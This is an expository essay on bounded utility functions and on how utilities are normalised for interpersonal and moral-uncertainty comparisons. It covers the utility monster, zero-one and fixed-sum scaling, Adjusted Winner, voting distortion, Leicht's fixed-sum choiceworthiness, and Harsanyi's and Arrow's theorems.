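# Bounded utility functions as a limit on preference strength, and where they fail

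## What a utility number says and what it leaves open

A utility function represents one person's preferences by assigning a number to each outcome. The person prefers outcomes with higher numbers, and the sizes of the gaps between the numbers show how the person would choose between gambles. Economists and philosophers often add these numbers across people to work out which policy is best for the group. Whoever has the strongest preferences, or just the biggest numbers, can then determine the result alone. The same problem arises for someone who is unsure which moral theory is right and weighs the verdicts of several, because a theory that treats every choice as enormously important outweighs the others.

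One remedy is to use bounded utility functions, whose values never go above one fixed number or below another. A popular proposal gives everyone the same upper and lower limits. To judge that proposal, we need to know which parts of a utility number are facts about the person and which are convention.

### From gambles to numbers

The standard account goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, rebuilt their proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It starts with a finite list of outcomes and a person who faces gambles over them. The person's preferences have to meet four conditions:

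- Completeness: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers p to q and q to r also prefers p to r.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r, some mix of p and r is better than q and some other mix is worse. Nothing is so good or so terrible that no odds could offset it.
- Independence: someone who prefers p to q also prefers a 60% chance of p to a 60% chance of q, when the other 40% brings the same thing in both cases.

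Independence is the contested axiom. Li mentions the Allais paradox, a well-known set of choices in which people tend to violate it. Expected utility theory predicts many real choices badly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that this does not settle whether people ought to follow it.

Given the four conditions, we can assign utilities by giving the person's best outcome 1 and the worst 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the one probability at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. In Li's example, the outcomes are holidays, with Paris the best and a remote village the worst. If the person is indifferent between Rome and a gamble with a 70% chance of Paris and a 30% chance of the village, Rome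 gets 0.7. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a complicated gamble with its matching Paris-or-village gamble, which reduces the whole gamble to a single chance of Paris. That chance is the gamble's expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, and the person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, however. If we multiply the three numbers by 10 and subtract 3, Paris has 7, Rome 4 and the village −3. An 80% chance of Paris still beats Rome, now by 5 to 4 instead of 0.8 to 0.7. In general, if v(x) = αu(x) + β with α positive, the expected value of v for any gamble is α times the expected value of u, plus β, since the probabilities add up to one. The ranking of gambles therefore stays the same. Li also proves the converse, that any two utility functions for the same preferences differ only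 in this way.

So a utility of 4 for Rome means nothing on its own. Rescaling preserves the ratios between differences in utility. On every scale, the difference between the village and Rome is seven tenths of the difference between the village and Paris. Preference strength, meaning how much more someone prefers one option to another, is a difference in utility, and such differences can be compared within one person.

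### Why two people's numbers do not add

Utility functions do not let us compare the size of one person's utility differences with another's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, give the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. Given only their utility functions, it is meaningless to say that the difference in utility between Alice's options is twice the difference between Bob's. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, complaining about adding up different people's happiness: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears."

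For example, Ann and Ben must choose one of three options, X, Y or Z. Ann's utilities for them are 10, 6 and 0, and Ben's are 0, 600 and 1000. The totals are 10 for X, 606 for Y and 1000 for Z, so Z, Ben's favorite, wins. But dividing Ben's utilities by ten thousand gives 0, 0.06 and 0.1, which represent his preferences just as well. The totals are then 10, 6.06 and 0.1, so X wins.

Only part of the arbitrariness causes this problem. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* distinguishes comparisons of utility levels (is Ann as well off with x as Ben is with y?) from comparisons of utility differences (does Ann gain as much from one change as Ben does from another?). Picking the option with the highest total requires only the second kind. Adding 50 to each of Ben's numbers adds 50 to every total and leaves the ranking unchanged, while multiplying them by 50 gives him fifty times the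 weight. The totals therefore require an exchange rate between Ann's unit and Ben's, which the numbers don't provide.

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa observed in 1957 that there seems to be no "outside thing" that both people could measure to fix the exchange rate between their utilities. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) work out when there is one. Their simplest case is a good that everyone values at a constant rate. If t more units of it always raise each person's utility by exactly t, then a utility difference of t is worth t units of that good to everyone. They extend the idea from physical goods to any consistent way of moving from one state of society to another. For some groups no common unit exists. For others several do, and each generally leads to a different ranking of the options. When the preferences are over gambles, one of these units yields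 relative utilitarianism, which gives each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1 and then adds. Another yields an unscaled sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between them takes further economic or moral considerations, so even people who accept the whole framework must still decide on the exchange rate.

### The utility monster

Robert Nozick gave the problem its moral form in *Constraints and Animals*, an extract from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Maximizing total utility then requires that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw", which Nozick considered plainly unacceptable. *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters* (Barta, 2024) gives a mathematical version in which each further unit of a resource brings the monster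 the same large gain, while ordinary people gain less from each unit the more they have. Maximizing the total therefore always means giving the next unit to the monster.

Barta goes through the usual replies. One can accept the conclusion and hand everything over to the monster, or forbid sacrificing people for the sake of the total, which was Nozick's own answer. Derek Parfit doubted the example because the monster's life would have to be millions of times more worth living than the best life we know of, which nobody can imagine. Barta replies that even a possible monster is a problem for a theory, and that someone may one day build one. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider that prospect and argue that most views outside utilitarianism face the problem too. Even if nobody violates anyone's rights, beings who stand to gain far more could have the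 stronger claim to state aid or scarce resources.

One can also deny that utilities are comparable between people at all. Then the claim that the monster gains more than the others lose has no meaning, and the monster is no longer a problem. But sums of utilities across people also become meaningless, as does the ordinary judgement that a stranger's broken leg matters more than one's own wet shoes. That seems to give up too much, and Barta adds that practical decisions often force us to act as if comparisons were possible.

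The utility monster matters when we add utilities because we cannot identify one from the numbers alone. Ben's 1000 might reflect a desperate need for Z, but it might equally reflect a small unit of measurement or a wish to win. In *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, Aziz (2019) notes that a rule that maximises the plain sum favours whoever has the most magnified utilities, and that a person who reports the highest number for every item receives every item.

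A moral theory can also dominate a decision as the monster does. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe someone who is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism and gives the remaining 0.0001% to a view that forbids lying unless the lie does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two views assign the same value to saving a life, weighing them by their probabilities implies that this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of lives.

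### A limit for one person and the same limit for all

A utility function u is bounded if there are two numbers, m and M, such that u(x) lies between them for every outcome x. This always holds for a finite list of outcomes, because the list has a worst and a best outcome. The condition is only a restriction when there are infinitely many outcomes. For example, valuing n further years of life at n gives a function with no upper limit, while valuing them at n/(n + 10) gives a bounded one. The second function assigns 0.5 to ten years and 0.9 to ninety, and approaches 1 without reaching it.

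Rescaling a utility function cannot add or remove an upper limit. An unbounded function divided by a billion still grows past every number, and a bounded function multiplied by a billion still has a limit, only a higher one. The height of the limit is therefore a convention, but whether someone's preferences have a limit is a fact about that person. It shows up in their choices, most clearly in gambles that offer a tiny chance of a vast gain.

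People often confuse bounded utility with the idea that everyone's utility should have the same limits. Only the second idea, which is a rule for comparing people, restrains a utility monster. Suppose a monster's utilities run from 0 to 1,000,000, while each of a thousand neighbours has utilities from 0 to 1. All of them are bounded. Moving every neighbour from best to worst lowers the total by 1,000, so the total still rises if the monster gains more than a thousandth of its own range. Barta does describe monsters whose gains taper off towards a ceiling, and in those cases the others eventually get a share. How long they wait depends on the size of the monster's unit, which the preferences don't determine.

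If everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1, the monster's influence is capped, but it can still win some disputes. Moving the monster from its worst outcome to its best counts for 1, so that gain can never justify taking two neighbours from their best to their worst, a total loss of 2. It can still outweigh a loss of a tenth of the range for each of two neighbours, which totals 0.2.

The rule that sets people's utility limits equal depends on the fact that they have limits. The philosopher Daniel Hausman made this point in a 1995 article, which Grilo (2026) summarizes in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. On an unbounded scale, the distance above and below any option is infinite for everyone, so position on the scale gives no basis for comparison. But Hausman would object to calling equal limits a separate rule. He argues that if utility is only a place in someone's ranking,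 two people at the top of their rankings have their preferences equally satisfied, and no appeal to fairness is needed. Even if he is right, his argument requires each ranking to have a top.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord point out other reasons for setting the limits equal. Someone may believe that some people have wider ranges, but set equal limits because it seems unfair to let a utility monster sway the result so much. Others may think there is no fact of the matter about whose range is wider, and set equal limits just to reach an equitable agreement.

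### Three ways to fix the exchange rate

Normalisation means rescaling different people's utilities so that one can add them. A rule can do this by making the limits equal, or other quantities instead. In the formulas below, u(x) is a person's utility for option x, and m and M are that person's lowest and highest utilities.

Zero-one scaling, also called range normalisation, gives everyone the same distance from worst to best:

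(u(x) − m) / (M − m)

Fixed-sum scaling gives everyone the same total to spread over the options, with Σ meaning the sum over all options y:

(u(x) − m) / Σ(u(y) − m)

Aziz defines the standard assumption in computer science more simply, as each person's utilities adding up to one. This works only if the zero already means something. If the zero is arbitrary, adding 1 to each of Ann's numbers doesn't change her preferences, but it would shrink the distance between her best and worst shares from 0.625 to about 0.526. Subtracting m first, as in a version that the economist Amartya Sen discussed in 1970, removes the problem.

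Variance scaling gives everyone the same spread around their own average:

(u(x) − μ) / σ

Here μ is the person's average utility, Σw(y)u(y), and σ is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance Σw(y)(u(y) − μ)². The weights w(y) add up to one and determine how much each option counts in setting the scale. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call them a measure over options. Variance scaling requires a finite variance, which some utility functions with no upper limit have.

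All three formulas are designed to cancel out any change in the unit or zero point of a utility scale. They are undefined for someone who is indifferent between all the options, because they would require dividing by zero. Such a person has no stake in the choice, so one can leave their utilities as they are.

For Ann and Ben, with equal weights on the three options, the results are as follows. Each cell adds Ann's number to Ben's.

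| Numbers used | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10 + 0 = 10 | 6 + 600 = 606 | 0 + 1000 = 1000 | Z |
| Zero-one | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | Y |
| Fixed-sum | 0.625 + 0 = 0.625 | 0.375 + 0.375 = 0.75 | 0 + 0.625 = 0.625 | Y |
| Variance | 1.14 − 1.30 = −0.16 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | −1.30 + 1.14 = −0.16 | Y |

Y is the compromise, and one argument for it can be made without an exchange rate. Ann and Ben each put Y at 0.6 of the way from worst to best, so both would rather have Y for certain than toss a coin between X and Z. If they had both put it at 0.4, X and Z would have tied ahead of Y under all three scalings.

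Y wins across a range of exchange rates between Ann's and Ben's utilities. If both people are on the zero-one scale and Ben's utilities are multiplied by k, X totals 1, Y totals 0.6 + 0.6k and Z totals k. Y therefore has the highest total for any k between two thirds and one and a half. Ann's favourite, X, wins below that range, and Ben's favourite, Z, wins above it. Adding the raw numbers is equivalent to setting k at 100.

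The three scalings agree here because the case is symmetrical. Ben's numbers are Ann's in reverse order, multiplied by a hundred. Later examples with more lopsided preferences show where the scalings disagree.

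## Equal totals: utilities that sum to one, and why many prefer a limit

Fixed-sum scaling gives each person one vote to divide among the options. Someone who cares about a single option can put the whole vote on it, and someone who would be happy with several can split it. Political scientists call a ballot like this cumulative voting. Nobody, including a utility monster, gets extra votes for having stronger feelings.

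Amartya Sen raised the scheme in 1970, but only to cast doubt on zero-one scaling, which gives everyone's worst option 0 and best option 1. In a passage that Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord quote, Sen calls the fairness argument for this scaling dubious because other schemes are just as symmetrical, such as giving the worst option 0 and "the value 1 to the sum of utilities from all alternatives". Both schemes treat people alike but can produce different winners, so anyone who wants to use one of them needs a further reason.

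### The case for one vote each

Aziz noticed that computer science papers on voting and the division of goods tend to justify equal totals by citing earlier papers or giving a reason or two, so he collected seven reasons. Normalising removes the arbitrary unit, and with it the crudest way of gaming the system. The numbers then measure the fraction of their possible happiness that people get, rather than the amount. Normalising also gives everyone an equal say. In some settings, one can read the numbers as probabilities, so 0.3 means that the person is 30% sure of liking an item. Aziz calls another reason "self-serving", which is that without some normalisation, researchers can prove very little about how well a voting rule performs.

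Most of these reasons support zero-one scaling just as well. The exception is equal say, which favours equal totals if we think of a say as a vote that people can use up.

Aziz's seventh reason was new. If an outcome achieves at least half of the highest possible total of normalised utilities, no other outcome can more than double everyone's utility, because that would more than double the total. The same argument works for any other fraction. Whether a person's utility doubles doesn't depend on the unit used to measure it, so the guarantee holds whatever the true exchange rate between people is, and even if there isn't one. This is a good answer to people who reject comparisons between persons. But the proof only requires adding up some positive multiple of each person's utility. Equal totals are one way to choose the multiples, and any other way would give the same guarantee.

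### Dividing goods with points

The best-known practical use of equal totals is Adjusted Winner, Steven Brams and Alan Taylor's procedure for dividing goods between two people. *Fair Division and Redistricting* (2014) mentions its use in divorce settlements. Each person spreads 100 points over the goods, and each item first goes to whoever gave it more points. The person who is ahead then hands items over until both have the same number of points. *Fair division with divisible and indivisible items* (2016) explains that items move in order of the ratio between the two people's points, starting with those on which they disagree least.

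For example, a couple are dividing a house, some savings and a boat. Alice gives them 60, 25 and 15 points, and Bob gives them 50, 20 and 30. Alice starts with the house and the savings, worth 85 points to her, and Bob starts with the boat, worth 30 to him. The house has the lower ratio of Alice's points to Bob's (60 to 50, against 25 to 20 for the savings), so it is the first to move from Alice to Bob. If they sell it and split the money equally, Alice has 30 + 25 = 55 points and Bob has 25 + 30 = 55.

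According to *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (2015), the result always has four attractive properties. Neither person prefers the other's share, each values their own share as much as the other values theirs, no other division would make one person better off without making the other worse off, and at most one item needs splitting.

Equal totals work well here because getting nothing is worth 0 to both people, which makes the zero meaningful, and getting everything is worth 100 to both, since the procedure adds up points across items. Each person's worst division is therefore at 0 and best division at 100, which is zero-one scaling. Equal totals over the items are thus the same rule as equal limits over the possible divisions. This reasoning doesn't carry over to most other decisions. The two rules differ when only one of the scored options can happen, as with candidates in an election.

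### The 2017 proposal against the utility monster

In a 2017 post on the forum LessWrong titled *Destroying the Utility Monster*, a user called DragonGod proposed using equal totals against the utility monster. The post lists every event that could benefit a person and scales the benefits to add up to 1, and it scales the harms to add up to −1. Suppose a cookie brings an ordinary person one unit of pleasure and the monster a hundred. If the monster also gets a hundred times as much from everything else, the cookie is the same fraction of the monster's total as of anyone else's, so the monster's advantage disappears. DragonGod defended this on grounds of equality, arguing that nobody has a right to a greater capacity for utility than others.

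Commenters objected to assigning utilities to separate events. Standard utility theory assigns them to whole outcomes, and the value of one event usually depends on what else happens. A left shoe is worth little without the right one. The original post also required that an event's not happening have the opposite utility to the event itself. One commenter pointed out that an event can fail to happen in many ways, with different utilities, so its absence has no single value. Another gave the example of a coworker unexpectedly bringing in cookies, which is pleasant, although the days without cookies aren't equally unpleasant. DragonGod dropped this requirement but kept the equal totals.

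A commenter also noticed that an infinite number of things could happen. If a fixed total of utility is divided among them all, each gets next to nothing. DragonGod had assumed that only a finite number of events can affect anyone, but the same problem arises when utilities are assigned to outcomes instead of events. Take the earlier function n/(n + 10) for n further years of life. Every outcome from one year upwards has a utility of at least 1/11, so the utilities add up to infinity and can't be rescaled to sum to one. If someone's utilities do sum to one, at most a hundred outcomes can have a utility of 0.01 or more, and there is no reason to think that people's preferences look like that.

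As one commenter put it, "You can have bounded utility functions without any of that." For example, n/(n + 10) stays below 1 whatever its values add up to.

One could save the scheme by replacing the sum with a weighted average, which can be finite when the sum isn't. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord show that this is a natural way to read Sen's version. If everyone faces the same number of options, giving everyone the same total above their worst option amounts to giving everyone the same distance between their worst option and their average. But the scheme was attractive because it gave each person a vote to divide, and using an average loses that feature.

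Another objection in the thread also applies to equal limits. The objection is that either bacteria have the same range of utility as people, or people are utility monsters compared with bacteria, in which case something else could be a utility monster compared with people. DragonGod replied that the system covers only humans. A commenter answered that this just assumes that utility monsters don't exist.

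### What equal totals guarantee in elections

Researchers have also used equal totals to prove how well voting rules work. Voters normally submit rankings, which don't show how much they care. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* with two options, a and b. Half the voters prefer a and half prefer b, so a rule that uses only the rankings can't tell which option is better and may choose a. But the voters who prefer a may barely care, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while the others have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a. With n voters, the rule has then chosen an option with a total utility of about n/4, a third of b's 3n/4.

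A rule's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible rankings and all the utilities that fit them. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. In the example the ratio is 3.

The distortion of plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, is easy to bound. Suppose there are m options:

- The winner has at least n/m first places.
- A voter's first choice gets at least 1/m of the vote, because the largest of m shares can't be below the average share.
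- So the winner's total is at least n/m², while no option can have more than n.

The distortion is therefore at most m². With ten options, the winner has at least a hundredth of the best option's total. This guarantee is weak, but Anshelevich and colleagues sketch a proof that no rule naming a single winner every time can improve on it by more than a constant factor. In some elections, whichever option the rule picks may be nearly worthless to everyone, while half the voters assign a utility of one half to an option it passed over. Other familiar rules do worse. The Borda count, which awards points by rank, has no guarantee at all, because it can elect an option that every voter ranks second and values at zero.

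Lotteries reduce distortion a great deal. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022) designed the first rule with a distortion of order √m, which earlier work had shown to be the lowest possible. For a hundred options, √m is 10 and m² is 10,000, though the results hold only up to constant factors. The rule draws on small committees of options, chosen so that as many voters as possible rank at least one member highly. Ignoring a large group's favourites is risky because that group may be the only one that cares much about the outcome.

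Without restrictions on utilities, these guarantees no longer hold. A rule that names a single winner can do arbitrarily badly, because one disappointed voter might have cared a million times more than everyone else. Picking an option at random has a distortion of at most m, since it picks the best option one time in m. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues note that no rule can do better than order m, so the voters' rankings are practically useless.

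This is the best technical argument for normalising utilities, but it isn't specific to equal totals. The same rule also achieves √m when everyone's favourite option has a utility of 1 and no option has a negative utility. The proof covers a broader class that Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues call balanced utilities, in which no option is worth more than 1 to a voter and each voter's total is at least 1, so totals can differ between voters. Equal totals have a small advantage if the rule must also give voters no reason to lie, because the best distortion is then of order √(m log m), compared with m^(2/3) when each voter's favourite has a utility of 1.

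Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, calculated exact distortion values for a family of lottery rules with up to five candidates. These are much better than the general formulas suggest, and they change which rules look best. The same paper proves that under equal totals the worst case always arises when each voter values their top few options equally and the rest at zero. Distortion also falls when voters give a bit more information. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026) considers ballots on which voters mark the options that reach each of t levels of utility. The best distortion for a single winner is then of order m^(1/(t+1)), so with two levels it is of order the cube root of m.

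All these ratios compare normalised totals, so if some voters have much more at stake than others, a rule with low distortion may still lose most of the available utility. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) calls the equal-totals assumption restrictive and instead assumes that every voter's utilities are drawn at random from the same distribution. Voters then have the same expected total, but their actual totals can differ.

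### Equal votes for moral theories

*Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness* (Leicht, 2023) applies equal totals to the choices of someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has the same number of points, say 100, divided among the available options according to how strongly the theory favours each one. For each option, the person multiplies each theory's points by the probability that the theory is correct and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total.

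Leicht compares this to a parliament in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its probability, an analogy from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If all the theories have the same total, only their probabilities determine how many votes they get. Leicht argues that fixing anything other than the total would give some theories more votes for reasons unrelated to how plausible they are. The scheme also handles absolute prohibitions. A theory on which murder is infinitely wrong can at most give 100 points to not murdering and 0 to murdering.

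Leicht claims that theories with equal votes can still treat some decisions as less important than others, because a theory on which the options differ little in value gives them similar numbers of points. Equal votes would be unattractive otherwise. One example is a choice between a world of a trillion people with 100 units of well-being each and a world of a hundred people with 101 each. A utilitarian who cares about total well-being compares 100 trillion with 10,100 and gives practically all 100 points to the large world. One who cares about average well-being compares 100 with 101 and gives 49.75 points to the large world and 50.25 to the small one. The gap is about 100 points on the total view and only half a point on the average view, so the large world wins if the total view has a probability above about 0.5%.

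That hardly seems like equal say. Someone who is 99% sure of the average view has to act on the total view, because nearly all of the average view's points go to two options that cancel out. Leicht wants this result because so little is at stake in the choice on the average view. But how little depends on where we put the zero.

If we measure the average view's numbers from a baseline of 99, the two worlds score 1 and 2. The view's preferences are the same, but its points are now 33.3 and 66.7, and the total view needs a probability of 25% to win. If we subtract the lower value first, as in Sen's version, the average view gives 0 and 100 points and the total view needs 50%. With only two options, Sen's version always gives all the points to one of them, as zero-one scaling does, so differences in stakes are lost. The two-option election above also has the weakness of depending on where zero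 is set, since voters can give half a vote to each option only if zero lies below both.

Leicht replies that most moral theories do have a meaningful zero, or at least meaningful ratios. For instance, twice as much welfare is twice as good. Any theory without a meaningful zero may be assigned whatever starting point best expresses how much is at stake according to that theory.

This works for some choices, but Leicht's scheme doesn't allow negative numbers, and a theory with a meaningful zero usually puts some options below it. If three options are worth 10, 0 and −10, the total is zero and we can't divide by it. Leicht's solution is to shift the numbers upwards, which discards the meaningful zero. Choosing a separate starting point for each theory doesn't help much either, because the choice can make the gap between two options anything from almost nothing to 100 points. We would need to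 know how much is at stake before we could use the scheme to measure it.

Theories that only rank options cause further trouble. Leicht gives them equally spaced points, with 0 for the worst option. When there are only two options, the points are always 100 and 0, so these theories have 200 times as much influence on the choice between the two worlds as the average view does. Leicht admits that this might seem unfair, but says that every choice is equally serious according to such theories, and that people who find this implausible can give them a lower probability.

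Leicht offers a similar solution for decisions with enormous stakes, such as preventing human extinction. People might assign consequentialism a higher probability in those decisions than in everyday life. That seems to mean changing the probability that a theory is true in order to change how much influence it has. But whether utilitarianism is true presumably doesn't depend on how much is at stake. Leicht concedes that the scheme limits very large differences in stakes when neither the points nor the probabilities can express them, and considers this acceptable because it keeps fanatical theories under control.

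### Wanting one thing and wanting anything else

Equal totals also treat opposite preferences unequally. Suppose a town is choosing one of four sites for a landfill. The owner of site A wants it there for the rent and has no preference among the other three sites. A neighbour of site A wants it at any of the other three and doesn't care which. Their preferences are exact opposites, and the neighbour would take the same risks to avoid site A as the owner would to get it.

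Under fixed-sum scaling, the owner gives site A a utility of 1, while the neighbour has to divide a total of 1 among the other three sites. Site A beats each of them by 1 to 1/3, so it takes three neighbours to cancel out one owner. With 101 possible sites, it would take a hundred. Under zero-one scaling, the neighbour gives each of the other three sites 1, so one neighbour cancels out one owner.

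Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use a general version of this case to reject Sen's scheme. They call a moral theory Top-Heavy if it rates most options about equally well and a few as far worse, and Bottom-Heavy if it rates most options about equally badly and a few as far better. Each is the other turned upside down, so a fair scale should give them equally large differences. Sen's scheme gives the Bottom-Heavy theory larger differences. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned fixing the distance between the average and the best option instead, which has the opposite bias. Zero-one scaling gives both theories differences of the same size.

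Leicht replies with an example in which a Bottom-Heavy theory gives four options 1, 1, 1 and 97 points, and a Top-Heavy theory gives them 33, 32, 32 and 3. If cost or inconvenience rules out a theory's top-ranked option, the Bottom-Heavy theory gives each remaining option only 1 point, while the Top-Heavy theory still gives its next option 32. Leicht concludes that someone who wants a ranking of all the options, or several good ones, shouldn't worry about the bias.

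But only differences in points affect which option wins, so giving two options 32 points each doesn't help either beat the other. Among the first three options, the Top-Heavy theory can influence the choice by just one point. Its larger numbers matter only in comparisons with the fourth option, where its gap is 29 or 30 points and the Bottom-Heavy theory's is 96.

The other reply is that a Top-Heavy theory deserves less influence on a single choice. It somewhat favors many options, whereas a Bottom-Heavy theory favors one in particular, and Leicht sees nothing wrong with giving more weight to the more definite opinion. This is a coherent view about voting, but a poor way to measure preference strength. Someone facing three tolerable outcomes and one terrible one also has Top-Heavy preferences. Under equal totals, that person has a third of the influence of someone facing one wonderful outcome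 and three mediocre ones, even if the first cares as much about avoiding the terrible outcome as the second does about getting the wonderful one.

### Counting one option as several

The neighbour loses influence by having several acceptable options. But how many options there are often depends on how finely we describe them.

Suppose Alice and Bob are planning a day out. Alice only wants to go to the museum, and Bob would be equally happy with the beach or the cinema. Neither cares how they get there, but they could list the museum as one option, as two (by bus or train), or as three (by bus, train or taxi). Alice divides her vote among the museum options, and Bob gives half a vote to the beach and half to the cinema.

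| How they list the museum | Fixed-sum total for each museum option | Fixed-sum total for B and for C | Fixed-sum result | Zero-one result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One option | 1 | 1/2 | A wins | Tie, 1 each |
| Two options | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tie | Tie, 1 each |
| Three options | 1/3 | 1/2 | A loses | Tie, 1 each |

The list of options has changed but Alice's and Bob's preferences have not, so whoever writes the list can decide the outcome. Under zero-one scaling the extra options make no difference, because Alice gives every museum option 1 however many there are, and Bob gives 1 to both the beach and the cinema.

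Leicht's own example is a choice between lying and not lying, which becomes a choice among three options if one distinguishes lying today from lying tomorrow. Leicht says that a single person deliberating about morality has no motive to rig the list, but accepts that the problem can still arise when that person tries to describe the options accurately. Leicht proposes weighting each option by how much of the range of possibilities it takes up, an idea borrowed from earlier work by MacAskill and colleagues. When one option becomes two, they share its weight, so each counts half as much towards the total.

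In symbols, we would divide u(x) by Σw(y)u(y) instead of Σu(y). Leicht's printed formula divides by the ordinary sum and then by the option's own weight, which doesn't work. Suppose someone equally likes the museum and the beach, their only two choices, which have equal weights. Once the museum becomes two options, the printed formula gives each museum option twice the beach's number. Putting the weights inside the sum avoids this.

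With that correction, splitting an option no longer changes the result. If the museum, the beach and the cinema each have a weight of a third, Alice's number for the museum is 3 and Bob's numbers for the beach and the cinema are 1.5 each, so the museum wins however many ways there are to travel. But someone who thinks of the choice as the museum or something else might give the museum a weight of a half and the other two a quarter each. Alice's number is then 2, Bob's are also 2, and all three options tie. So Alice and Bob have to agree on the weights before they can compare their preferences.

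## Equal limits: utilities between zero and one

Relative utilitarianism scales each party's utilities from zero to one and adds them up. The most immediate reason to favor it is that it stops one party from deciding everything. The scaling doesn't require weights on the options.

The near-certain utilitarian from earlier gives a probability of 0.0001% to a theory that allows a lie only if it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If both theories value a life equally, this person may lie only if doing so saves more than about 10⁹⁴ lives, a millionth of 10¹⁰⁰, though only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) treats this as a general problem for anyone who weights each moral theory's valuations by the theory's probability, because theories with tiny probabilities can then dominate.

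With common limits, a lie can lower utility under the strict theory by at most 1, its whole range, which becomes 0.000001 when weighted by the theory's one-in-a-million probability. Lying is therefore the better choice whenever it does more good than about a millionth of utilitarianism's range. If that range runs from saving nobody to saving all eight billion people alive, the person may lie only to save more than about 8,000 lives. That threshold still seems high given that the strict theory is almost certainly false, but making the theory stricter, with 10¹⁰⁰⁰ in place of 10¹⁰⁰, no longer raises it. If the scale covers only the decision at hand, such as whether to tell a lie that would save one stranger, utilitarianism also has its whole range at stake, and the weights favor lying by 999,999 to 1.

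### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The limits are a convenient fix, but their defenders also derive them from conditions on how society should rank options. The derivation starts with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955.

Harsanyi supposed that society, or whoever judges on its behalf, ranks gambles too, and made two assumptions. Society's preferences meet the same conditions as a rational individual's, so society also maximises expected utility. And society respects unanimity: if everyone likes p at least as much as q, so does society, and if at least one of them strictly prefers p, society does too. Economists call this second assumption the strong Pareto condition. It follows that society's utility for any gamble is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with positive weights:

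U(p) = w₁u₁(p) + w₂u₂(p) + … + wₙuₙ(p) + c

To see why society's utility function U has to be a weighted sum of individual utilities, suppose four options a, b, c and d are worth 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 to Ann and 0, 1, 0.2 and 0.8 to Ben. A coin toss between a and b and a coin toss between c and d both have an expected utility of 0.5 for each person. Ann and Ben are therefore indifferent between the two tosses, so society must be too, and U(a) + U(b) = U(c) + U(d). Any weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities satisfies this equation. Multiplying their utilities doesn't, because the products are 0 and 0 for a and b, which add up to 0, but 0.1 and 0.4 for c and d, which add up to 0.5.

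Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, and later economists supplied several other proofs. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) gives one that uses ties like this one. The proof removes options such as d one at a time, until the remaining options are so varied that any ranking society might have of them fits some weighted sum of individuals' utilities. The ties then fix society's utility for each removed option.

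The theorem does not determine the weights, because Harsanyi's assumptions allow any positive k. When Ann and Ben were choosing between X, Y and Z, the winner depended on k, the number by which we multiplied Ben's utilities. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that the weights may even depend on what people want. A planner who thinks that preferring a to b shows bad taste could give almost no weight to people with that preference, and a planner who wants to protect minorities could give extra weight to someone with unusual preferences. The theorem permits both as long as the planner never overrules a unanimous preference.

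### Weakening Arrow's independence condition

One way to fix the weights is to ask how society's ranking should change when people's preferences change. Kenneth Arrow approached voting this way in the 1950s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, he required a rule to work whatever people's preferences are, always produce a consistent ordering, respect unanimity and not simply copy one person's preferences. He also required independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that society's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are at least three options.

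Defenders of relative utilitarianism give up the independence condition. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) notes that the condition rules out spoilers, candidates who change the winner by splitting another candidate's support. But Maskin considers it stricter than necessary to rule out spoilers, and objects that it makes a voting rule insensitive to how strongly voters feel.

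*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) gives an example with the same structure as Ann and Ben's choice. Ann ranks X first and Z last, Ben does the reverse, and both put Y at the same fraction of the way from worst to best. If that fraction is 0.99, Y is almost as good as each person's first choice, while at 0.01 it is almost as bad as their last. Neither person's ranking changes between the two cases, so Arrow's condition requires society to rank the three options the same way in both.

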